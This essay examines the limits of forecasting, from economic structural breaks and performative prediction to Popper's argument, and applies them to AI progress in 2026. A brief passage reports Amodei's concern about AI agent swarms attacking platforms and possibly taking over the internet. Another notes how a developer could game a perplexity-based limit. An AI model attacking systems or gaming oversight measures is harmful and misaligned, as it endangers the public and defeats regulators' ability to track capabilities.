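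The argument also leaves open how much the relations shift in practice. Keynesian economists who tested for such shifts generally looked elsewhere for the causes of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Lucas's own remedy was to study how people behave under stable, well-understood policy rules. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, notes that this remedy is open to Lucas's own objection, and proposes modelling the government's choices as well. (People can react to a published forecast as well as to a policy, which is a separate problem.)

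### A structural break in numbers

A structural break is a lasting change in the relations that generate the data. Suppose that a quantity *y*, such as the growth rate, tends to return to a normal level *μ* and closes half of the gap each period:

*y*(*t*) = *μ* + 0.5(*y*(*t*−1) − *μ*) + noise

For years *μ* is 2, and a forecaster knows the equation exactly. Then *μ* falls to 0 and the forecaster does not notice. The forecaster still predicts 1 + 0.5*y*(*t*−1), but the outcome now averages 0.5*y*(*t*−1), so the forecast is too high by 1 on average for as long as the forecaster keeps the old *μ*. New data do not correct this error, because each new value of *y* changes the forecast and the expected outcome by the same amount.

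The table covers the first four periods after the break, with the noise left out. It compares the old equation with two simple alternatives. One repeats the last value. The other, called an intercept correction, takes the old equation's forecast and subtracts the amount by which its previous forecast was too high.

| Period after the break | Outcome | Old equation | Last value repeated | Old equation with correction |
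|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Repeating the last value uses no theory, but from the second period on it forecasts better than an equation that was perfect until the break. It starts each forecast from the current value of *y* and doesn't assume that *y* will return to its old normal level. The corrected equation does even better here because the break changed only the normal level, not how fast *y* returns to it.

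Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, compare such methods to insurance, which has to be paid for even in years when nothing goes wrong. If the noise has variance *σ*², the old equation's average squared error is *σ*² before the break and *σ*² + 1 after it. Repeating the last value gives an error of 1.33*σ*² before the break and again once *y* has settled. The corrected equation gives 2*σ*², because it carries the last period's noise into the next forecast. With *σ*² = 0.25, the old equation's error rises from 0.25 to 1.25, while the alternatives have errors of 0.33 and 0.5. If *σ*² is above 3, the old equation remains the most accurate of the three even after the break.

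Some kinds of change do more damage than others. Castle and colleagues show that if the average level stays the same and only the strength of the influences changes, errors get larger, but the forecasts are not consistently too high or too low. If nothing shifts, even a model that leaves out important variables will forecast about as well as it fitted the past. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, used this approach to help explain the results of forecasting competitions, where simple methods often do well.

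Castle and colleagues fitted several models to British data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast annual economic growth one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011, a period that included the financial crisis. An equation based on past growth had a typical error of 1.65 percentage points, slightly worse than the 1.61 from repeating the last figure. With an intercept correction, the same equation's error fell to 0.98. The estimates from before the crisis were therefore still useful, even though the uncorrected equation had failed. The test was easier than real forecasting because it used figures as they stood in July 2011, not the first estimates available at the time.

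British output fell by 6% in 2008–09, three times as much as in the early 1990s, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. An equation that linked unemployment to growth alone predicted a much larger rise. One that also included interest rates, which the Bank of England had cut sharply, forecast well. Castle and colleagues describe the relation behind it as roughly constant for 150 years. In Haavelmo's terms, that relation had more autonomy than the growth-only relation. Even so, simple methods beat the broader equation in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the level of unemployment shifted.

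### Forty-four years of German forecasts

If economists' knowledge remained useful, their forecasts should have improved as data, computers and theories did. *Has the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?* (Heilemann and Stekler, 2012) scored forecasts of German growth and inflation made about a year ahead, for 1967 to 2010. The forecasts came from a group of research institutes, a council of economic experts, the federal government and the OECD. On average, the institutes missed growth by about 1.5 percentage points and the government by 1.1, with the other two in between. Typical errors were 30–50% smaller than if the forecasters had assumed that last year's growth would continue, so they had some skill.

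The ranges in the table cover the four forecasters. The relative error is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. A relative error of 1 means the forecasts were no better than predicting the decade's average every year, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

| | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth: average error, in points | 1.3–1.9 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.1–1.7 |
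| Growth: relative error | 0.7–0.9 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Inflation: average error, in points | 0.8–1.3 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Inflation: relative error | 0.7–0.8 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.9–1.1 |

Errors in growth forecasts shrank in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned to about their 1970s level. Errors in inflation forecasts fell by half and stayed low. But by the 2000s inflation was so steady that guessing the same rate every time would have done about as well, so the small errors of that decade are little evidence of skill.

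Two years account for most of the change in growth errors. In 1975 output fell by 3.5%, although all four forecasters had expected growth of at least 2%. In 2009 it fell by 5%, and even the government, which published its forecast that January, expected a fall of only 2.5%. Without those two years, the forecasts that Heilemann and Stekler list have an average error of about one percentage point in every decade. Forecasters had therefore gained little skill at predicting growth in ordinary years, so the financial crisis cannot have erased much.

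### Other countries and recent years

Older evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Fildes and Stekler (1999) called it an open question whether American and British forecasts had improved. They cite a long-running University of Michigan model whose errors in forecasting growth, relative to the variability of growth, fell steadily from the 1950s to the 1980s, and a comparison of thirteen European countries that found no improvement.

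*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) compared the Bank of England's inflation forecasts for 2014–18 with those for 2019–23, a period that included the inflation surge of 2022. The Bank's average error one year ahead rose from 0.87 to 2.39 percentage points. Inflation had also become harder to predict by any method, and the error from repeating the latest figure rose from 1.32 to 3.09 points. The Bank's error was 34% smaller than that baseline in the first period and 23% smaller in the second. Two years ahead, its advantage fell from 55% to 14%, and a simple equation based on past inflation did as well as the Bank.

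Forecast errors for 2025 were less dramatic. In Central Banking's *Central banks predict growth more accurately than inflation*, a 2026 survey of 31 central banks, 61% said their growth errors were roughly in line with the historical average, and 48% said the same of their inflation errors. Among the rest, more reported below-average errors than above-average ones. In *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*, Gascon (2025) judged American forecasts for the year rather accurate.

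Inflation forecasts for Sweden and Romania had the one-sided errors that an unnoticed shift produces. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) reports that the forecasts Sweden's central bank made in 2023 and 2024 were too low for 2025 inflation, with larger errors at longer horizons. The magazine *The Market for Ideas* cites a report by Romania's central bank on eight successive forecasts of inflation for December 2025, all of which were below the actual figure of 9.69%. These eight errors are weaker evidence of a break than errors for eight different months would be, because one late surprise could have made most of the forecasts too low.

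### Shocks, revised data and too few recessions

Structural breaks are only one possible reason for the poor record. A large shock, such as a jump in energy prices, can ruin a forecast even if every relation in the economy stays the same. The Bank of England's figures partly support this explanation. The median error of its forecasts one year ahead rose only from 0.93 to 1.20 points, so a few extreme quarters caused most of the increase in the average.

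Heilemann and Stekler tried to measure how much of the error comes from outside events. They took a model of the German economy and gave it the true values of inputs that forecasters have to guess, such as world trade, interest rates and the oil price. For the 1980s, its average error for growth was 0.6 points, about 60% of the four forecasters' error. Its inflation forecasts were no better than theirs. Forecasters with perfect knowledge of outside events would therefore have avoided a good part of the growth error, but they could not have gained that knowledge by learning more about the German economy.

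Economists are also unsure of the starting state. In Germany, the first and final figures for a year's growth differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points between 1968 and 1999. Revisions can also change how accurate an old forecast appears. Fildes and Stekler report that the same forecasts of American growth for 1971–76 had an average error of 1.86 points when scored against the data available in 1976, and 1.55 points against the data available in 1985.

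Bad data also make breaks harder to recognise. Suppose the latest growth figure is one point lower than expected. The forecaster should lower the next forecast if a break has occurred, but ignore the figure if it is an error that the statistical office will later revise. Castle and colleagues point out that a single observation is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

Finally, there are few independent cases. Forty-four years of German forecasts include only five recessions. The four forecasters tend to be wrong at the same time, so they don't provide four independent samples. In Britain, about 90% of forecasters predicted too much growth in 1990–92. Coroneo's comparison uses 20 quarters in each half, and a single episode dominates the second half.

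With so little data, it is hard to say how much of the record is due to breaks, but the German figures suggest that breaks are not the whole explanation. If forecasters had been learning steadily and losing their knowledge only in crises, their errors should have fallen clearly during the calmer years between 1975 and 2009. The average growth error in those decades fell only from about 1.0 to 0.9 points.

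### The retained share

A flat record of forecast skill can mean that forecasters learn little each year, that breaks are frequent, or that each break destroys most of what they know. A small model shows how these possibilities interact. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that forecasters gain *g* units of skill every year. With probability *p*, a structural break then occurs and leaves only a fraction *r* of their total skill, the retained share. If average skill at the end of one year is *S*, then a year later it is

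*q*(*S* + *g*), with *q* = (1 − *p*) + *pr* = 1 − *p*(1 − *r*)

Average skill stops growing when the yearly gain equals the expected loss, so that *S* = *q*(*S* + *g*). Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *qg* / (1 − *q*)

The table uses *p* = 0.2, or one break every five years on average. This rate is plausible for an economy, since Castle and colleagues mark about ten shifts in British growth between 1955 and 2011. The forecasters start with no skill.

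| Retained share, *r* | *q* | Average skill after 40 years | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 4*g* | 4*g* |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9*g* | 9*g* |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 27*g* | 49*g* |
| 1 | 1 | 40*g* | No limit |

When breaks destroy everything forecasters have learned, they never accumulate more than about four years' worth of learning. When 90% of it survives, they are still improving after forty years, and an outsider could easily mistake their field for one with fixed laws. Changing relations therefore limit how much skill can accumulate, though the limit can be high. They do not by themselves prevent skill from accumulating, which is what the original argument about AI assumed.

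The frequency and severity of breaks affect the long-run average only through the product *p*(1 − *r*). Losing all skill every ten years has the same effect as losing half of it every five. Forecasters can do little about how often breaks happen, but they can raise *r* somewhat, for example by using an intercept correction to keep the parts of an old equation that still work.

Forecasters can also collect knowledge that is less likely to go out of date, such as how large their errors usually are. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2024) uses the International Monetary Fund's past forecast errors to put ranges around the Fund's new forecasts of growth and inflation. The ranges contained the outcomes about as often as they should, and the method performed as well as or better than more complex models.

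The model leaves out the tendency of real gains to shrink as a field matures, and the limits that chance or chaos sets on any forecaster. A single *r* also hides large differences between kinds of forecast. If the inflation surge counts as one break, the Bank of England kept about two-thirds of its advantage over the simple baseline in forecasts one year ahead, but only a quarter in forecasts two years ahead. Those fractions come from one episode that was partly a shock, so they are at best a rough indication that *r* is lower for longer forecasts.

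For forecasts of AI progress, the question is how large *r* is. The main concern is a paradigm change, a change in how AI systems are built that alters how inputs such as computing power turn into abilities. After such a change, a trend line fitted to one generation of systems might be no more useful than the test driver's table after someone has changed the engine. A record of how far earlier forecasts missed, and in which direction, is more likely to remain useful.

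## Forecasts that change what they predict

Lucas dealt with people who adapt to a government's policy. People can also adapt to a published forecast, which is the third way AI is supposed to differ from the weather. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. Reflexive forecasts can still be correct, and under some conditions forecasters can learn to make them well.

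### Storms, damage and emissions

A hurricane forecast changes the damage a hurricane does, because people board up their windows and leave, but it does not change the hurricane itself. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, which had stronger winds, struck the same country in November 2007 and killed about 3,400, after warnings had sent well over a million people to safer places. Embankments and the place of landfall also affected the death toll. A prediction of Sidr's death toll based on the 1970 cyclone would have been nearly a hundred times too high, partly because the storm forecast was right. Meteorologists avoid this problem by scoring their forecasts on wind, rain and pressure instead of deaths.

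An evacuation disturbs the air, and in a chaotic atmosphere even a small disturbance can alter the weather weeks later. But the change is as likely to move the weather toward the forecast as away from it, so it does not bias the forecasts.

Climate projections are different because they depend on emissions, which people may cut in response. Climate scientists publish projections for several possible paths of emissions and can later check them against the path that emissions actually took. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did this in 2019 for 17 old projections of global temperature. Ten matched the observations without adjustment, and fourteen matched once the researchers allowed for the difference between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other outside influences. This adjustment let them separate errors in the assumed emissions from errors in the physics.

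If people could deliberately change the weather, even a ten-day forecast could affect the weather it predicts. From 1962 to 1983, the US government tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds, without proven success. If seeding had worked, the governing equations would have stayed the same, but forecasters would also have had to predict which storms officials would seed after reading the forecast.

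### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In the 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank whose depositors hear that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The prediction was false at first but came true because the depositors believed it. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. For example, a forecast of a shortage of engineers can attract so many students to engineering that the shortage never arrives.

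A forecaster might try to allow for the reaction and publish a corrected forecast. But people will react to the corrected forecast too, which calls for another correction, and so on. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to a critic, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani recall that this endless regress had led people to believe that correct public predictions in the social sciences might be impossible.

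Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, had shown that the regress can end. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year for election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. Let *f* be the published forecast and *R*(*f*) the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast is correct if *R*(*f*) = *f*. Suppose the outcome must lie between 0 and 100, and *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If the forecast is 0, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, it cannot be higher. *R*(*f*) − *f* must therefore equal zero somewhere from 0 to 100, and the forecast at that point is correct. The proof for several linked quantities uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

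For example, suppose that an analyst forecasts how many large data centres companies will start building next year. If companies that read a high forecast are afraid of falling behind, the outcome might be

*y* = 6 + 0.4*f*

The forecast is correct when *f* = 6 + 0.4*f*, which gives *f* = 10. If they are afraid of a glut instead, the outcome might be

*y* = 14 − 0.4*f*

and the correct forecast is again 10. An analyst who doesn't know either formula can still get there by using each year's outcome as the next year's forecast:

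| Year | Forecast (fear of falling behind) | Outcome | Forecast (fear of a glut) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.4 | 14 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 9.36 | 8.4 | 10.64 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 9.74 | 10.64 | 9.74 |

Once the forecast reaches 10, it is right every year, even though it still affects the outcome. So an accurate record doesn't prove that a forecast had no influence.

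The two conditions matter. If the outcome were *y* = 6 + *f*, with no upper limit, every forecast would be 6 too low. Real companies run out of money, so their response must level off. There can also be more than one correct forecast. In Merton's example, "the bank will survive" and "the bank will fail" are each correct if depositors believe it, so even perfect knowledge of the depositors would not determine which to publish. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

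Yes-or-no forecasts can fail for a simpler reason. Suppose that the police prevent an attack whenever an analyst publicly predicts it, and that otherwise the attack goes ahead. Then any definite public forecast the analyst makes will be wrong, although a private one could be right.

A forecast of an attack can be correct even though the police respond to it, if it states a probability and they take stronger precautions the higher that probability is. For example, if publishing a probability *p* makes the true chance of an attack 0.8 − 0.6*p*, then a forecast of 50% is correct. But if the police do nothing below 50% and prevent every attack at 50% or above, the true chance is 80% after any forecast below 50% and zero after any other, so no forecast is correct. A company that promised to stop training its AI whenever forecasters put the risk of disaster above some fixed level could create the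 same problem.

### Learning from data that respond

The 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast can exist, but a forecaster may have no formula for how people will react. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies whether such a forecaster can find a good forecast by trial and error. In one example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges applicants it considers risky a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, which changes the data used to train the bank's next model.

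Let *θ* again stand for a model's adjustable numbers, and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that arises when the bank uses that model. Standard methods assume a single fixed distribution, whereas here every model produces its own. A common way to cope is to retrain the model repeatedly. The bank collects the cases that arose under the current model, *θ*ₜ, and chooses the next one by

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the smallest average loss *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

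where the loss *ℓ* measures the error. If retraining returns the model already in use, Perdomo and colleagues call that model performatively stable. It is the best model for the data that it helps to create.

Three numbers determine whether retraining is guaranteed to reach such a model:

- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If *θ* changes by one unit, the distribution shifts by at most *ε*, measured as the smallest average distance by which the cases would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.
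- *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. If *β* is large, a small shift in the data can have a strong pull on the model.
- *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If *γ* is small, the minimum lies in a nearly flat valley, and a slight pull can move it a long way.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If *ε* is smaller than *γ*/*β*, this factor is below 1, so retraining converges to the stable model.

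For a forecast of a single number scored by its squared error, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so the condition is *ε* < 1. In the data-centre examples *ε* is 0.4, so each forecast was 60% closer to 10 than the one before.

Now suppose companies react more strongly, with *y* = 22 − 1.2*f*. The correct forecast is still 10, but an analyst who begins with 9 moves to 11.2, then 8.56, then 11.73, getting further away each time. The analyst can fix this by making smaller changes, such as by averaging the last forecast and the last outcome to get the next forecast. The rule then becomes 11 − 0.1*f*, and the forecasts quickly approach 10. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes more sophisticated methods, including one that combines results from several earlier rounds of training and one that prepares for a range of possible distributions.

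A stable model does not always have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises slightly with the forecast. In one version, a forecast of 72.2% is stable because heads then comes up 72.2% of the time. A forecast of 75% raises the true chance to only 72.5%, but its average squared error is lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because a more biased coin is easier to predict. So forecasters who care only about their scores have a small incentive to exaggerate.

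Later work has relaxed the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory to neural networks by assuming that the data respond to a model's predictions rather than its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Any such method converges to a stable result, but that result can be a random mixture of models. In the police example, an analyst could choose at random between forecasts of 49% and 51%. Attacks would then happen half of the time, which matches the average forecast. Each individual forecast would still mislead its readers, because an attack would follow every forecast of 49% and no forecast of 51%.

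Forecasters also need to know whether they caused a change in their data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem for data that arrive continuously.

The support for this is mostly mathematical. The credit-scoring test by Perdomo and colleagues used real loan records but simulated the applicants' reactions. The theory also assumes that people always react to the same model in the same way. If they do, and the reaction is not too strong, forecasters can learn to allow for it like any other regularity, so people's reactions alone need not stop forecasters from improving. A reaction that keeps changing is a much more serious obstacle, because it amounts to a series of structural breaks.

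### The chip industry's roadmap

Moore's law is the best-known forecast that became a plan. It predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, at first every year and later every two years. From 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association turned it into a roadmap with dates for each new generation of chips. A chip maker cannot use a new generation of machines without suitable chemicals and design software, and the suppliers of each are reluctant to invest unless the others do. A shared date reduces the risk of investing alone. The roadmap also marked technical requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, which gave researchers specific targets.

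The roadmap's influence on research targets and investment plans is well documented, and Gordon Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. How much the roadmap accelerated progress is conjecture. The number of components on a chip had already been doubling regularly for decades before the first edition, so the roadmap cannot be the main cause of the trend. Companies do seem to have tried to beat its schedule. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with features of 0.18 micrometres for 2001, and the 1997 edition brought the date forward to 1999, but the 1994 dates may simply have been too cautious. The roadmap could help companies coordinate investment but could not remove physical limits, and further shrinking had become slower and more expensive by the time the industry published the last edition in 2016.

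The roadmap probably sped up AI progress, because faster chips make larger training runs affordable. Few of the engineers who worked to it in the 1990s were probably thinking about neural networks.

### Warnings about AI

In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* was published, US Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read it. In September 2026 its lead author, Kokotajlo, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies were trying to automate their own research, and that he guessed they had a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

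These records show that people paid attention to the forecasts, but not that the forecasts influenced a decision. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes alarm in Congress that September after people at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat called for Congress to act "with urgency". But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as of late November, the states had led on regulation rather than Congress.

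Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A scenario of rapid progress may frighten politicians into slowing AI down, or it may persuade investors and governments that they are in a race they must win. Lifland's group, which forecasts fast progress, wants the slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If governments agreed, the group's forecasts might turn out wrong because readers had believed them.

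The evidence is somewhat better for a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

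In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, the delay was mainly to allow time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was a precaution, not a reaction to a security incident. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Both measures would slow progress. The forecast may have contributed to them, but Amodei had other reasons, and Anthropic might have done the same without it.

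They are also small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate and assumes Anthropic may need six more generations of models once AI begins to improve itself without human guidance. Six waits would total twelve weeks, which is a long time for companies only a few months apart but would hardly affect the accuracy of a forecast that gives a 50% chance of the event happening after 2028.

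People's reactions to such warnings have already changed. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense then, because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weaker models of the time. By 2026, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce those risks. A forecaster who had learned from 2023 how AI companies respond to warnings would have been misled in 2026, because *D*, in the language of performative prediction, had changed.

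In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from AI depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a single published probability of catastrophe is incomplete without an assumption about how people will respond.

### A limit based on a trend

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist used a forecast to propose a limit on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). A common form is log-perplexity, the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that came next. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability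 of about one half.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same data from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects from recent progress that "transformative capabilities" will appear as models enter the range from 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. A model developer would have taken about eleven months to cross a range that wide at the old rate, and would take about seven weeks at the new one.

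Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss curve. The forecast thus had a documented effect on what two competing companies disclosed, and it prompted a debate about limits. It is still only a prediction that the limits would slow progress. If companies adopted them, the loss would stop falling along the line from which Pachocki had extrapolated.

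Such a limit could also make loss less useful for forecasting. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Companies that could not lower their loss further would have more reason to improve this second stage, which would make the old relation between loss and ability less reliable.

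Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing one. Auditors would spot that trick, but there may be subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, although they prefer others. They expect it to slow progress at first, while companies keep discovering better training methods that they cannot yet use. If the limit were later lifted or a company broke it, progress could quickly return to near its earlier trend. A milestone forecast for 2027 might then arrive much later than predicted, and one forecast for 2030 roughly on time.

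Concern about competitors can make forecasting harder even if nobody changes the pace of development. METR, an evaluation organisation, had access to confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki had a similar concern about publishing OpenAI's losses but decided that shared safety measures mattered more. Both companies evidently believe that data about progress can help competitors, though neither has shown that it speeds them up. Meanwhile, outside forecasters have less data.

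One partial remedy is to make separate forecasts for different reactions, as climate scientists do for different emissions. Anthropic takes a step in this direction in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it says it would expect its published figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. But such forecasts are harder to score than climate projections. Hausfather's group could correct for actual emissions because physics connects emissions to temperature. If AI companies adopt a limit that no earlier forecast assumed, forecasters have no comparable equations to work out what their predictions should have been.

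## Predicting the pace of invention without knowing the inventions

Even if nobody reacted to forecasts of AI progress, forecasters would still have to predict the results of discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* that this is impossible in principle. The book attacks the idea that scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict its course.

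### Popper's argument

Slightly shortened, the steps are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism, which aims at such a science, therefore fails.

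Step 2 needs the most support. Popper held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a computer, can predict its own future results, and that the same is true of a whole society of scientists. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. That person has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so has already invented it.

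Popper thought his argument still allowed some social prediction. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, quotes a passage from the preface in which Popper accepts that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions. His argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that they "may be influenced by the growth of our knowledge".

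Read strictly, this rules out predicting the price of a solar panel in 2040, which depends on what engineers learn by then. But step 3 does not follow from step 2 for every quantity. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn down next year, but can predict roughly how many will. Suppose that ten independent improvements a year each cut a product's cost by 1% on average, and that each cut typically varies by one percentage point. The total cut is then about 10%, give or take 3 points, whatever the improvements turn out to be. If one big invention supplies the whole 10% and is just as uncertain relative to its size, the cut is 10%, give or take 10 points. The pace of progress should therefore be easier to predict when it depends on many small inventions than when it depends on a few large ones.

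Popper's second objection applies to rates as well. Unlike a law, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and one that has persisted for centuries can change within a decade. Haavelmo made much the same point about relations with little autonomy. Only past data can show whether technological trends last long enough to be useful.

There is some evidence that what will be invented is harder to predict than how fast invention will proceed. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) reviewed the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had picked and judged the picks poor. It suggested watching instead for technologies that are already improving rapidly.

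### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. The general form is

*c* = *bx*^(−*w*)

where *c* is the cost of one unit, *x* the number of units produced so far, and *b* and *w* are fitted numbers. If *w* is 0.32, each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8. The cost falls by 20% between the hundredth unit and the two-hundredth, and by another 20% by the four-hundredth.

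This rule originally described improvement through practice rather than invention. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later users applied the formula to products whose designs changed repeatedly, such as solar panels, and this wider version is the one that bears on Popper's argument.

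Moore's law, in its general form, uses time instead of production:

*c* = *c*₀*e*^(−*rt*)

where *c*₀ is the cost at the start, *t* the number of years since then and *r* the yearly rate of decline. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in the past, they fitted the laws to earlier data only, forecast the costs that followed, and compared the forecasts with the real costs.

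Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A rule based on yearly production alone was worse at short range. A rule that combined Wright's law with Moore's fitted the past well, but extra terms can fit accidents that do not recur, and its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

It is surprising that a rule about production and a rule about time perform almost equally well. The economist Devendra Sahal had offered an explanation in 1979. If total production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, the two laws describe the same curve, with

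*w* = *r*/*g*

For example, if a cost falls by 10% a year and production doubles every three years, the cost falls by about 27% with each doubling. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and that the fitted values of *w* were close to *r*/*g*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when one law misses badly, the other usually misses by a similar amount in the same direction.

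The two laws give different predictions when production suddenly speeds up or slows down. Under Wright's law, costs should then fall faster or slower, while under Moore's law they should keep falling at the same rate. The database had too few such cases to decide between the laws. Our World in Data describes a study of one such case, the Second World War, when the fighting rather than low prices drove demand for weapons. Costs fell quickly as production rose, and more slowly after the war. This supports the causal reading of Wright's law, that producing more lowers costs, at least for mass production. A forecaster who uses Wright's law still has to predict how much people will produce, which Moore's law doesn't require.

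### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went a step further and asked how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t*−1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* the average yearly change (negative if the technology is improving), and *n* a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so if a new process makes a product unusually cheap one year, later progress starts from that lower cost. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and applies the average yearly change, rather than expecting a return to an old trend line. The simple methods that handled economic breaks best also started from the latest figure.

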